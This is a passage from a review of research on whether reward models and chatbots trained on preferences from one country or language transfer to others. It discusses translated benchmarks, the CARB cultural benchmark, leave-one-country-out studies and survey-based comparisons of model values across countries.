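Translated comparisons can't show whether preferences differ between cultures, because they keep the original annotators' choices. Suppose American annotators prefer a frank wedding note to an apologetic one. If a program translates both notes into Korean, the frank note is still labeled as preferred, even though no Korean person has chosen between them. A reward model trained on such data learns an American preference in Korean, and a test translated from American comparisons counts that preference as correct.

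In the three-factor model, translation fixes ρ at 1, as the genetic simulations did for ρ_b, so only the tracking factor can reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues avoided this by using ratings that people gave in each language. But their main task was summarizing, and people in different countries probably want much the same thing from a summary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgments may vary more on culture-specific tasks.

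*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* uses a model tuned on English preferences to score responses in other languages, and cites both 2024 papers as evidence that this kind of transfer works. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports results on reasoning tasks for every pairing of training and test language. Training data in the target language mattered more for languages with fewer resources, such as Swahili and Telugu. However, reasoning tasks have right answers, so these results may not carry over to preferences.

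*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer in the opposite direction. It trained one reward model on about 8,000 comparisons by fluent speakers of 13 languages other than English, and another on about 32,000 English comparisons. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell good answers from subtly wrong ones, the multilingual model scored 82.4 percent and the English one 79.9 percent. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the English model scored 73.7 percent and the multilingual one 69.4 percent.

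Length explains much of the difference on RM-Bench. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, the English model's accuracy fell from 85 to 60 percent, but the multilingual model's fell only from 85 to 78 percent. Evidently, the English annotators had taught their model to rely on length more than the multilingual annotators had. Language may not be the reason, since a different company managed the multilingual annotators and their prompts may have been easier.

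### Leaving one country out

Two studies from October 2026 trained other kinds of predictors on every country but one and tested them on the country left out. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,600 YouTube comments from channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three people from each country labeled whether each of that country's comments referred to gender and, if so, whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral.

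Koch and colleagues scored their classifiers with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, weights every category equally, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Their best classifier scored 0.84 at detecting references to gender when it was trained and tested in the same country, and 0.75 when the training data came from the other two countries. For judging the attitude toward gender, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.47. Both scores fell even though the other two countries supplied about 2.5 times as much training data.

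The larger loss for attitudes might mean that people in the three countries disagree more about what is demeaning than about what refers to gender. But the comments, the languages and the annotators all changed at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of different judgments from the effect of unfamiliar slang.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used World Values Survey answers from 24 countries to predict whether a person thinks AI is good or bad for humanity. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a random person with a favorable view above a random person with an unfavorable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Models averaged 0.731 when trained on a country's own respondents and 0.654 when trained on the other 23 countries. Models trained on the other countries scored below 0.55 in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

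The best predictor overall was the belief that science and technology make the world better. People who held it usually viewed AI more favorably, but Flanders and Nungsari found no clear link in those four countries taken together. A model trained elsewhere would rely on a signal that is missing there, much as a polygenic score relies on stand-ins for causal variants that may not work in a new population. In some countries, even models trained on local data predicted poorly, with scores as low as 0.535, so a low score after transfer doesn't by itself show that transfer caused a large loss.

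### Tuning on different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied whose opinions a language model learned from. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, using German translations where needed. They then tuned separate models on ratings from women and from men, from liberals and from conservatives, and from White and from Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They did not tune a separate model for each country.

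Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 4.7 points. Models tuned on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than those tuned on men's. How disagreement among raters was handled had a larger effect, with the use of every rating lowering toxicity by about 8 points more than the use of the majority's rating.

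OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did all this scoring. The results show that the choice of raters changes a model's behavior, even with the same prompts and equal amounts of data. Whether conservatives, for example, would prefer the model tuned on conservatives' ratings remains unknown. To find out, members of every group would have to judge every model.

### The missing experiment

A full counterpart to the genetic studies would use each population as both source and target. With five countries, researchers would train one reward model per country and test each model in all five, giving 25 accuracies. Everyone would judge the same prompts and responses, and each reward model would learn from the same number of comparisons. Several people in each country would judge every test pair so that researchers could calculate the agreement ceilings.

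No published study appears to have done this for countries. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a language-processing competition, has a table of the right shape for three datasets of preferences about humor:

| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on ScaleAI | Trained on H.Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 72% | 61% |
| ScaleAI | 52% | 64% | 61% |
| H.Arena | 51% | 66% | 77% |

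On Reddit's comparisons, the ScaleAI model scored 11 points below a model trained on Reddit's own data, which got 83 percent. The ScaleAI model was more accurate on Reddit than on its own dataset, but Reddit's comparisons were easier to predict, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model improved in transfer. The seven-country experiment never tested one country's model on another country's data, so it has no comparable figures for Mexico or South Africa.

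The full design would also make it possible to estimate ρ without training a reward model. In the three-factor model, the preferences of two people from different populations have a correlation of ρ√(c₁c₂), so

$$\rho = \frac{\text{correlation between people from different populations}}{\sqrt{c_1 c_2}}$$

Suppose that in each country, two people from that country agree on 67 percent of pairs, and that two people from different countries agree on 63 percent. The conversion formula gives correlations of 0.50 and 0.40, so ρ is 0.8. After accounting for ρ and the agreement ceilings, researchers could attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to tracking.

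Such an experiment would need much larger test sets than PRISM provides. To measure a drop from 70 to 64 percent to within three percentage points, researchers would need about 1,900 independent comparisons in each country, roughly 15 times as many as Mexico had.

Other studies use parts of this design. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tuned a language model on the same number of comparisons about the local culture, foreign cultures or a mixture of the two, once for Chinese and once for Arabic. Training only on comparisons about foreign cultures gave the worst results on questions about the local culture, and training on the mixture gave the best. But native speakers of the same language rated the responses to both kinds of question, so the experiment varied the subject of the questions, not the population whose preferences the model learned.

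*PLURAL* (2026) used human judges in several target countries but tested only one tuned model. In India, judges preferred its responses to those of the untuned model 72 percent of the time. The figure was 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The researchers also planned to include Malaysia and Zimbabwe but couldn't find enough participants there.

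The data for a first attempt may already exist. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues collected about 1,000 choices per prompt in each country, plenty to estimate ρ and the agreement ceilings on those prompts. The survey's 60 prompts are too few to train a useful reward model, but the Community Alignment dataset covers the same countries and probably has enough comparisons to train one for each. The survey could then serve as the shared test.

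## Benchmarks and audits of existing reward models

Testing a finished reward model is much cheaper than training a new one for every country. Researchers need only prompts, candidate responses and labels showing which response should score higher. The result depends heavily on who chose the labels, and in multilingual tests the labels often come from translations or from language models.

### Translated benchmarks

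RewardBench, the standard English test, presents pairs of responses on chat, safety and reasoning. M-RewardBench translates about 2,870 of these comparisons into more than 20 other languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) attributes the translations to professional human translators, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe machine translation in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. In either case, the labels come from the English version, so the benchmark tests how well a reward model handles other languages, not whether it fits local preferences.

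*mR3* (2025) cites M-RewardBench as evidence that reward models do worse outside English. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports that INF-ORM, a leading reward model, scores 95.0 percent on the English original. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that it scores about 90 percent on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese versions, so changing the language lowers its score by roughly five points. Newer models have raised the scores, and in *CroCo* (2026) a reward model with only 8 billion parameters beat the models that M-RewardBench's creators first tested.

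### CARB: ten cultures, one right answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the Community Alignment dataset) built a benchmark called CARB to test cultural awareness directly. It has 8,576 questions in ten languages, each standing for a culture: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. The questions cover four domains:

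- **Commonsense knowledge**, such as etiquette, from reference works on national customs.
- **Values**, from the World Values Survey.
- **Safety**, from collections of toxic text.
- **Language**, mainly idioms.

Each question comes with four responses, and the reward model must give the highest score to the one labeled correct. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time.

Language models wrote most of the responses. A strong model received the question and reference material about the culture to write the right response, and other models received material about a different culture to write the three wrong ones. One question is which statements about Chinese etiquette are true. The right response says that tipping is considered demeaning because it resembles a superior giving alms to an inferior. Two of the wrong responses describe tipping as a normal way to show appreciation.

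Three student annotators checked 200 questions per culture using the source material and GPT-4's back-translations, so they were mostly checking facts against a reference. The paper's main text reports agreement of over 80 percent, but its appendix gives 72 percent on whether the right responses were culturally appropriate and 81 percent on whether the wrong ones were false. When GPT-4 checked the whole benchmark, the figures were 65 and 85 percent, respectively. When a reward model disagrees with a label, the label may therefore sometimes be wrong.

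Reward models did consistently well on safety, with most scores around 80 percent, and worst on values. A single right answer also makes least sense for the values questions. In one, the model must play a Japanese person and rate, from 1 to 10, how much it agrees that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The response marked correct agrees at about 80 percent and mentions advanced medical equipment. Many Japanese respondents would choose another number, so a low score on values may partly reflect disagreement among people in the same country.

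Accuracy about customs also doesn't guarantee accuracy about preferences. A reward model could correctly favor answers that say tipping is unusual in China and still mispredict whether Chinese users like long or short answers. Customs and preferences are related, since people probably dislike false statements about their own country, but CARB contains no choices by ordinary users, so it can't be used to estimate ρ or an agreement ceiling.

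### Scores by language

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared score-only reward models with text judges. Score-only models, like those described so far, output a number for each response. Text judges are language models that write a short explanation and then name the best response. Most of the text judges they tested were general-purpose chatbots with no special training as reward models.

| Model | Type | English | German | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | All ten |
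|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Text judge | 71.5% | 83.4% | 81.4% | 78.4% | 69.9% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Text judge | 71.5% | 85.3% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text judge | 66.8% | 84.5% | 80.7% | 74.3% | 68.6% | 74.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Score-only | 75.9% | 78.1% | 74.9% | 69.9% | 67.6% | 73.0% |
| INF-ORM | Score-only | 77.5% | 75.3% | 71.9% | 64.3% | 66.9% | 71.0% |

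*Share of CARB questions on which the model picked the right response out of four, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues.*

INF-ORM did best in English, at 77.5 percent, and worst in Vietnamese, at 64.3 percent. English was among the three best languages for all three score-only models in the overall top ten, and among the three worst for all seven text judges.

The benchmark's mix of questions probably explains part of the text judges' low English scores. Values questions, the hardest kind, make up 39 percent of the English, Spanish and Arabic sets but only 24 percent of the others. If all questions count equally, a judge that gets 55 percent of values questions and 80 percent of the rest right in every language would score about 70 percent in English and 74 percent in German.

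Some of the English language questions also have candidate answers that are hard to rank. One asks for the most appropriate way to decline a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. All three candidates shown are polite, and the one labeled right ends with "I'd love to join another time." Text judges gave them nearly equal scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the judges, but office workers might also disagree about which answer is best.

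Comparing two models on the same questions avoids these problems. INF-ORM beat Qwen3-235B by 6 points in English and trailed it by 14 in Vietnamese. The difficulty of either set can't explain that reversal, which we would expect if INF-ORM's training had suited it mainly to English. However, Qwen3-235B is more than three times as large and was one of the 24 models that wrote the responses. The text judges were also told to consider the culture in question, unlike the score-only models.

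The comparison also can't separate language from culture, because CARB's questions about Vietnam are in Vietnamese. INF-ORM may process Vietnamese poorly, lack information about Vietnam, or both. Testing it on the same questions in English would help to tell these apart. Language ability seems unlikely to explain the differences among Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, since INF-ORM's M-RewardBench scores in those languages were within 1.4 points of one another, while its CARB scores ranged from 66.9 to 73.6 percent.

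These percentages cannot be used in the earlier formula for converting pairwise accuracy into R². In Vietnamese, INF-ORM ranked the right response above all three others on 64.3 percent of questions. On the rest, it may have ranked the right response above two, one or none of the others. Its pairwise accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent, too wide a range to calculate relative accuracy.

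### Tests of surface cues

A reward model could do well on CARB by learning proxy features, such as the word "Chinese" in a response about China. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested for this by editing correct responses to 100 questions in each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. One edit changed the content, for example by describing Chinese people as individualists instead of collectivists. The others changed only the surface, by removing the name of the culture, translating the response into another language, or rephrasing it.

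The researchers tested five score-only models and five text judges. The best score-only model and the two best text judges reacted most strongly to the change of content. The other seven reacted more to the surface edits, which resembles a polygenic score's reliance on stand-in variants.

But two of the three surface edits also change how useful the response is. The researchers acknowledge that removing the name of the culture can make a response unclear. Someone who asks a question in Chinese will usually want the answer in Chinese, so a reward model should probably give a Spanish one a lower score. Rephrasing, the cleanest test, had the smallest effect. The text judges' results are also indirect, because the researchers measured how likely each judge was to generate the response. In a separate check, this measure had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the judges' stated choices.

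A related test translated each response into ten languages and compared the scores. A reward model built on Qwen was most consistent when the prompt was in Chinese, while two others, built on Llama and Gemma, favored English. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the languages in the original language models' training text. That would fit Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit values from the language models they start from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues developed a training method called Think-as-Locals to reduce reliance on surface cues.

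### From benchmark scores to chatbot behavior

A benchmark is more useful if it predicts what happens when a reward model guides a chatbot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had 20 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from four language models, on three tests of cultural knowledge. The reward models' ranking on these tests had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with their ranking on CARB and 0.27 with their ranking on M-RewardBench.

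A second experiment used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model by reinforcement learning. CARB scores explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the trained models' results, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10 percent.

The second contrast depends partly on one reward model, whose listed M-RewardBench score of 31 percent is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. Without that model, the share that M-RewardBench explains on one of the two tests rises from about 2 to 35 percent, while CARB still explains about 67 percent.

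CARB therefore seems to be the better guide to how much a trained chatbot will know about other cultures. It is less clear whether people in those cultures would prefer the chatbot. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, GPT-4o graded the answers against reference answers. Its grades correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators, but the instructions asked about accuracy, detail and relevance rather than preference.

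### When neither response contains a mistake

People in most countries want correct code and true statements, so a reward model that detects errors well might keep most of its accuracy in a new population. Preferences about style are more likely to differ. *Beyond Correctness* tested how well reward models predict these preferences in responses without errors.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study from the Chinese technology company ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts, including stories, poems, scripts and advertisements. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15 percent of them for errors or for ignoring the prompt. Four annotators fluent in English and seven native Mandarin speakers rated creative quality from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training.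 A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

Four score-only reward models averaged 52.7 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. This corresponds to an R² of less than 0.01 under the conversion formula. Average accuracy was similar in English (52.3 percent) and Chinese (53.1 percent), but both were so close to chance that accuracy had little room to drop between the two languages.

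One of the four models in the average, RM-Mistral-7B, got 62.6 percent on the English pairs, which is clearly better than chance with 1,200 pairs. AceMath, which was built for mathematics, and another of the four have the same English results in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth, which suggests a copying mistake. Leaving out one of those two results would raise the overall average to 53.5 percent.

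The paper also reports that accuracy varies widely between genres, from 18.2 percent for one reward model on Chinese poetry to 81.8 percent for another. But those percentages equal 2/11 and 9/11, so they probably come from only about 11 poems.

The three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, averaging 64.6 percent accuracy across both languages. The paper's abstract gives their accuracy as 81.8 percent, which is the best model's score in English. General-purpose language models acting as judges, some of which also reason at length, got only 53.9 percent, so writing out an explanation isn't enough by itself.

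Results on CARB also cast doubt on reasoning as a general solution. The model that scored 81.8 percent belongs to the RM-R1 family and is built on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. On CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, an RM-R1 model of the same size and base scored 54.6 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for the ordinary Qwen model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of such models to training mostly on mathematics and code.

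### Whose opinions reward models reward

Another way to audit a reward model is to compare its scores with survey answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions on which people disagree. One set came from American opinion polls and another from PRISM. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent:

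$$\text{share of answer } a = \frac{e^{r_a}}{\sum_b e^{r_b}}$$

Elle then measured how closely these shares matched the answers of different groups, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one.

The match varied more between reward models than between groups. For all PRISM participants, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But in the American polls, the models' rankings of groups by match were broadly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education comparatively well, and people with more extreme political views comparatively poorly.

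Some of this pattern could come from converting scores into shares. If a reward model scores three answers at 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the shares are 37, 33 and 30 percent. A model with such flat scores will match any evenly divided group, even if it has learned nothing about that group's opinions, and it will match a group with strong common views poorly. An older OpenAssistant model with about 7 billion parameters had the best match on PRISM, but what appears to be the same model ranked near the bottom on CARB. Comparing the answer each group prefers with the answer each model scores highest would be less sensitive to the size of the scores.

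Elle also tried telling the reward models whose opinion to represent, for example by adding a short biography to the prompt. This changed the match very little, and most models did better without it. The seven models were mostly small, and Elle collected most of the results in 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

### Benchmark scores and social bias

Ghazaryan and Dönmez asked whether reward models that do better on RewardBench are also less biased. They tested 27 models in English, 16 of them dedicated reward models. In one test, each model scored two continuations of a sentence, one that fit a stereotype and one that contradicted it.

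Overall figures averaged out large differences between kinds of stereotype. One popular Skywork reward model preferred the stereotype in about 51 percent of all pairs, close to an even split, but the rate was 64 percent for pairs about gender, 58 percent for occupations, 43 percent for race and 40 percent for religion.

Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The correlations for race and religion came mainly from differences between families of language models. Within a family, benchmark scores had almost no relation to avoiding these stereotypes.

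Avoiding stereotypes could also make a reward model less useful. InternLM2-7B avoided them most among the five models studied closely, but it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56 percent of pairs. This preference reversed when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, so the result of a bias test can depend on its wording.

These tests also reflect particular norms, since their English sentences concern stereotypes that the datasets' creators recognized. A reward model that avoids those stereotypes may still favor others, such as ones about caste in India or region in China. To find out, researchers would need people from each country to identify which sentences repeat a local stereotype.

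### Image scorers and local raters

*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that score how well an image fits a prompt. The prompts describe everyday scenes and celebrations in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Four image generators made 3,637 images, and three people from the relevant country rated each one.

UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on human judgments of images and other content, was the best at scoring fit to the prompt. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings, compared with 0.38 between one human and another. It came close to the level of agreement between two people, but a perfect scorer would exceed that level.

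In the three-factor model, the correlation between two people's ratings is c, so a perfect scorer's correlation with one person's ratings would be √c = √0.38 ≈ 0.62. UnifiedReward's correlation was half that, which gives a quarter of the possible R². If the researchers compared it with the average of the three ratings, the ceiling was higher and UnifiedReward fell further short. This calculation is approximate because it treats rank correlations as ordinary ones.

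General preference data still helped. The language model underlying UnifiedReward had a correlation of only 0.17 before it was trained as a scorer, and that training did not focus on cultural scenes. Many of the image preferences of people in the ten countries were apparently common enough for a model to learn from ordinary examples.

The correlations combine all ten countries, so they don't show where the scorers did worst, but the raters' complaints give a clue. In Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil, about two-thirds of the complaints were about something the prompt named. In Japan and Iran, only about a third were, and most were about things the prompt left unstated, such as a missing ritual or the wrong clothing. TIFA, one of the weaker scorers, checks only what the prompt names, so it could catch most of the problems raters reported in Poland but would miss most of those reported in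 Iran.

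## Language models in use: whose preferences they match

Chatbot users see the responses of a language model trained on a reward model's scores, so the reward model's cultural errors affect them only if training passes those errors on to the language model. In the reinforcement-learning experiment with CARB, reward models that did better on cultural questions usually produced language models that did better too. In other experiments, much less carried over.

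### From reward model to language model

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) ran an early test on the reward model for Starling, a chatbot whose developers released both. They had the model score answers to the question "Where are you from?" Answers naming English-speaking Western countries got higher scores than those naming countries in the Middle East and Africa.

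They then took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in each of 181 countries as the answer. On average, the reward model ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. For 21 countries that Americans had rated in Gallup polls, its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Americans' ranking in 2017 and 0.85 with their ranking in 2023.

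The language model trained with these scores did not show the same pattern. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries by the probability the language model assigned to each answer. This ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's and was much closer to that of Mistral, the language model from which Starling was built. They suggest that this part of the reward model had no effect because the training prompts rarely asked for opinions about countries. The measures also differ, since a sentence's probability depends partly on how often a country's name appears in text.

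Later work found that an earlier stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, often matters more. In this stage, which usually comes before a reward model is used, developers train the language model to imitate example responses. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama and Qwen models through both stages, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each response as supportive, neutral or opposed.

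Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model to imitate real chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset. Its probability of giving a neutral response about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of this training. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on a standard preference dataset then shifted the model's stances by up to 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change. The researchers call such changes minimal, but a 20-point shift is not negligible.

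The changes were small partly because the two responses in a typical comparison differ in length or tone but rarely in stance. The researchers therefore generated 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. Training a language model directly on pairs that favored the supportive response raised its support for immigration by 53 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward model moved support by 2 points at most, whichever response the data favored.

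Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. The penalty that Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic was tiny compared with typical differences in reward, so their reward model could have had much more influence. How much cultural error passes from a reward model to a language model therefore depends on how the language model is trained, and researchers have to measure it in the finished language model.

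### Twenty-one models and the five-country survey

Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models the same everyday prompts that people had seen in the five-country survey. The models wrote their own responses, and GPT-4o compared each one with the balanced response from the survey. The researchers scored and averaged these judgments as they had people's choices, giving each model a score on both dimensions. Higher scores meant more secular-rational and more self-expressive responses. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 80 to 91 percent of the time.

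In English, almost all of the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expressive side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41 percent of people scored at least that high on both.

People's scores leave out the times they picked the default response, which was popular and usually leaned the same way as the 21 models. So the 41 percent is not the share of people who would like the models' responses.

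Few choices remained, so chance also affected people's scores. Suppose the lowest model score was 0.5 on both dimensions and each person made three random choices per dimension. A person would then have a 63 percent chance of scoring at least 0.5 on a given dimension and a 40 percent chance of doing so on both. People with no preferences could therefore have produced nearly the same figure. The evidence that the models lean in one direction is stronger, because their scores average many more responses.

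The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival-oriented responses. When prompted for an introduction to a paper about Wikipedia, a small Llama model mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi.

This shift doesn't necessarily make the Hindi responses a better match for people in India, whose preferences on these dimensions resembled those in the other four countries. The models are also no longer current; one of the newer ones was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

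### Matching survey answers around the world

Researchers can cover many more countries by asking a language model questions from existing surveys. An early resource for this was GlobalOpinionQA, a 2023 dataset of 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys, with people's answers. For each question, researchers compare the model's probability of giving each answer with the share of a country's people who gave it. The similarity is 1 minus a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

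$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left( p_a \log_2 \frac{p_a}{m_a} + q_a \log_2 \frac{q_a}{m_a} \right)$$

Here p_a is the share of people who chose answer a, q_a is the model's probability of choosing it, and m_a is the average of the two. If 70 percent of people say yes and the model's probability of yes is 50 percent, the similarity is 0.97. If 90 percent of people say yes and the model's probability stays at 50 percent, the similarity is 0.85. A difference of a few hundredths in similarity can reflect a substantial difference in answers.

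Ryan and colleagues used 245 of these questions to compare language models before and after their training as chatbots. Before this training, Llama 2 was 0.3 points more similar to the United States than to Jordan, and 2.5 points less similar to the United States than to Nigeria. Afterward, it was more similar to the United States than to either country, by 4.5 points for Jordan and 3.5 points for Nigeria. The gaps between the United States and Germany or Australia did not change significantly.

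Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, tested whether a language model's answers match people's less closely in countries that are culturally more distant from the United States. They asked one of OpenAI's GPT models each World Values Survey question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. They measured the match in each country as the correlation between the model's answers and people's average answers across 262 survey variables. Across the 49 countries with a known cultural distance, the correlation between match and distance was −0.70, so the match was generally weaker in more distant countries. This figure comes from the survey answers, although the paper's abstract links it to cognitive tasks.

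The result resembles the way polygenic scores lose accuracy with genetic distance, but part of it follows from the method. Cultural distance is also calculated from the World Values Survey, so a model that answered exactly like Americans would almost inevitably match culturally distant countries less well. The match also correlated at 0.85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Wealth and schooling might therefore explain the pattern at least as well as cultural distance.

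A test of thinking style avoids the problem of using the same survey twice. Respondents choose which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies more often pair things by category, such as hair and beard, while people elsewhere more often pair things that are used together, such as hair and shampoo. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

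*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) tested five older language models and also found that they matched WEIRD countries better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaned furthest toward these countries. BLOOM, an open model trained on many languages, leaned least, which might reflect its more varied training text. But BLOOM also differs from the GPT models in size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

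### Country and social group in recent models

These comparisons treat each country as a single group. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, separated country from 15 social characteristics, including education, income and religion. They compared ten models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The match between a person and a model on one question with R possible answers was

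$$1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

A scale from 0 to 10 has 11 possible answers, so if a person answers 3 and a model answers 7, the match is 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. The model's score for that person is the average match over all questions.

Averaged over the models, scores were highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, a gap of 0.09. The largest gap for any social characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims. People with more education and income tended to match the models better. Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's sample to have the same mix of social groups, and the differences between countries barely changed, so social makeup doesn't explain them.

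For most models, country alone explained 15 to 22 percent of the variation in people's scores. The 15 social characteristics together explained about as much or less, and country and social characteristics combined explained 28 to 43 percent. Country explained much less in the surveys about chatbots, only 3 to 6 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that each score here averages dozens of answers, which cancels out much of the inconsistency in single answers.

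How much country matters also depends on which questions are asked. On 21 questions about personal values, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT and DeepSeek models than on the full set, which included political and social issues. Two countries can therefore look very different on one set of questions and similar on another, even with the same people and the same model.

The scores are less useful for ranking the models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest average scores, 0.75 and 0.71, but both tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale. An answer of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 scores at least 0.55 whatever the person thinks. The researchers also asked every question in English, so the results might differ for people who use the models in Swedish or Bulgarian.

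### What the annotators contribute

A poor match with people in Bulgaria or Nigeria could come from the annotator pool or from other parts of training. If a developer's home country largely determined a model's values, Chinese models should match Chinese people better than American models do. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce are justifiable.

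All the models analyzed answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity was about 0.30 higher for Americans, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese reduced this tendency only slightly.

Part of the gap may come from differences in how much people within each population agree with one another. On the moral questionnaire, even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. This could happen if Americans agree more with one another, just as a reward model can be more accurate in a population with a higher agreement ceiling. But every model leaned toward Americans much more than the Chinese average did, so agreement alone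 doesn't explain the gap. Haslett and colleagues didn't study who the companies' annotators were, so the results can't rule out an effect of the annotators.

Pretraining text may also influence whose preferences a model matches. Christian and colleagues traced the difference in values between reward models built on Llama and Gemma to the original language models, before any training on preferences. The difference was still clear in two reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method may have helped to preserve it.

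The preferences used to train a chatbot may come from another model rather than directly from people. Of the four chatbots that Ryan and colleagues studied, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human feedback. Starling, Tülu 2 and Zephyr learned from choices made by GPT-4, but they also moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Starling's reward model also learned its ranking of countries from GPT-4's choices. Human annotators may still have influenced these models indirectly, since OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-4.

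Written principles can also guide AI feedback. Anthropic has had a language model judge which of two responses is better using a list of principles, called a constitution, drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The people who choose and word the principles influence the result without comparing any responses themselves. When Anthropic experimented with letting the public help write a constitution, it recruited only Americans.

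Outsiders often can't tell how much each source contributed. Ryan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had described its annotators in the InstructGPT paper, but that most human-written preference datasets since then had not described theirs. Meta did not release the preference data for Llama 2 Chat. The research datasets PRISM and Community Alignment do describe their participants, but these people may differ from those a company hires. Even a full description of a company's annotators would not show how much they changed its chatbot. To measure that, the company would have to train two versions that differ only in whose comparisons they learned from.

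## Corrections through data: whom to ask and what to show them

A company that wants its reward model to work better in Japan can ask people there to compare responses. It then has to decide whether to train on the new comparisons alone or to add the much larger set it already has from the United States. Geneticists face the same decision when they have a little local data and a lot of European data.

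### Pooling two populations

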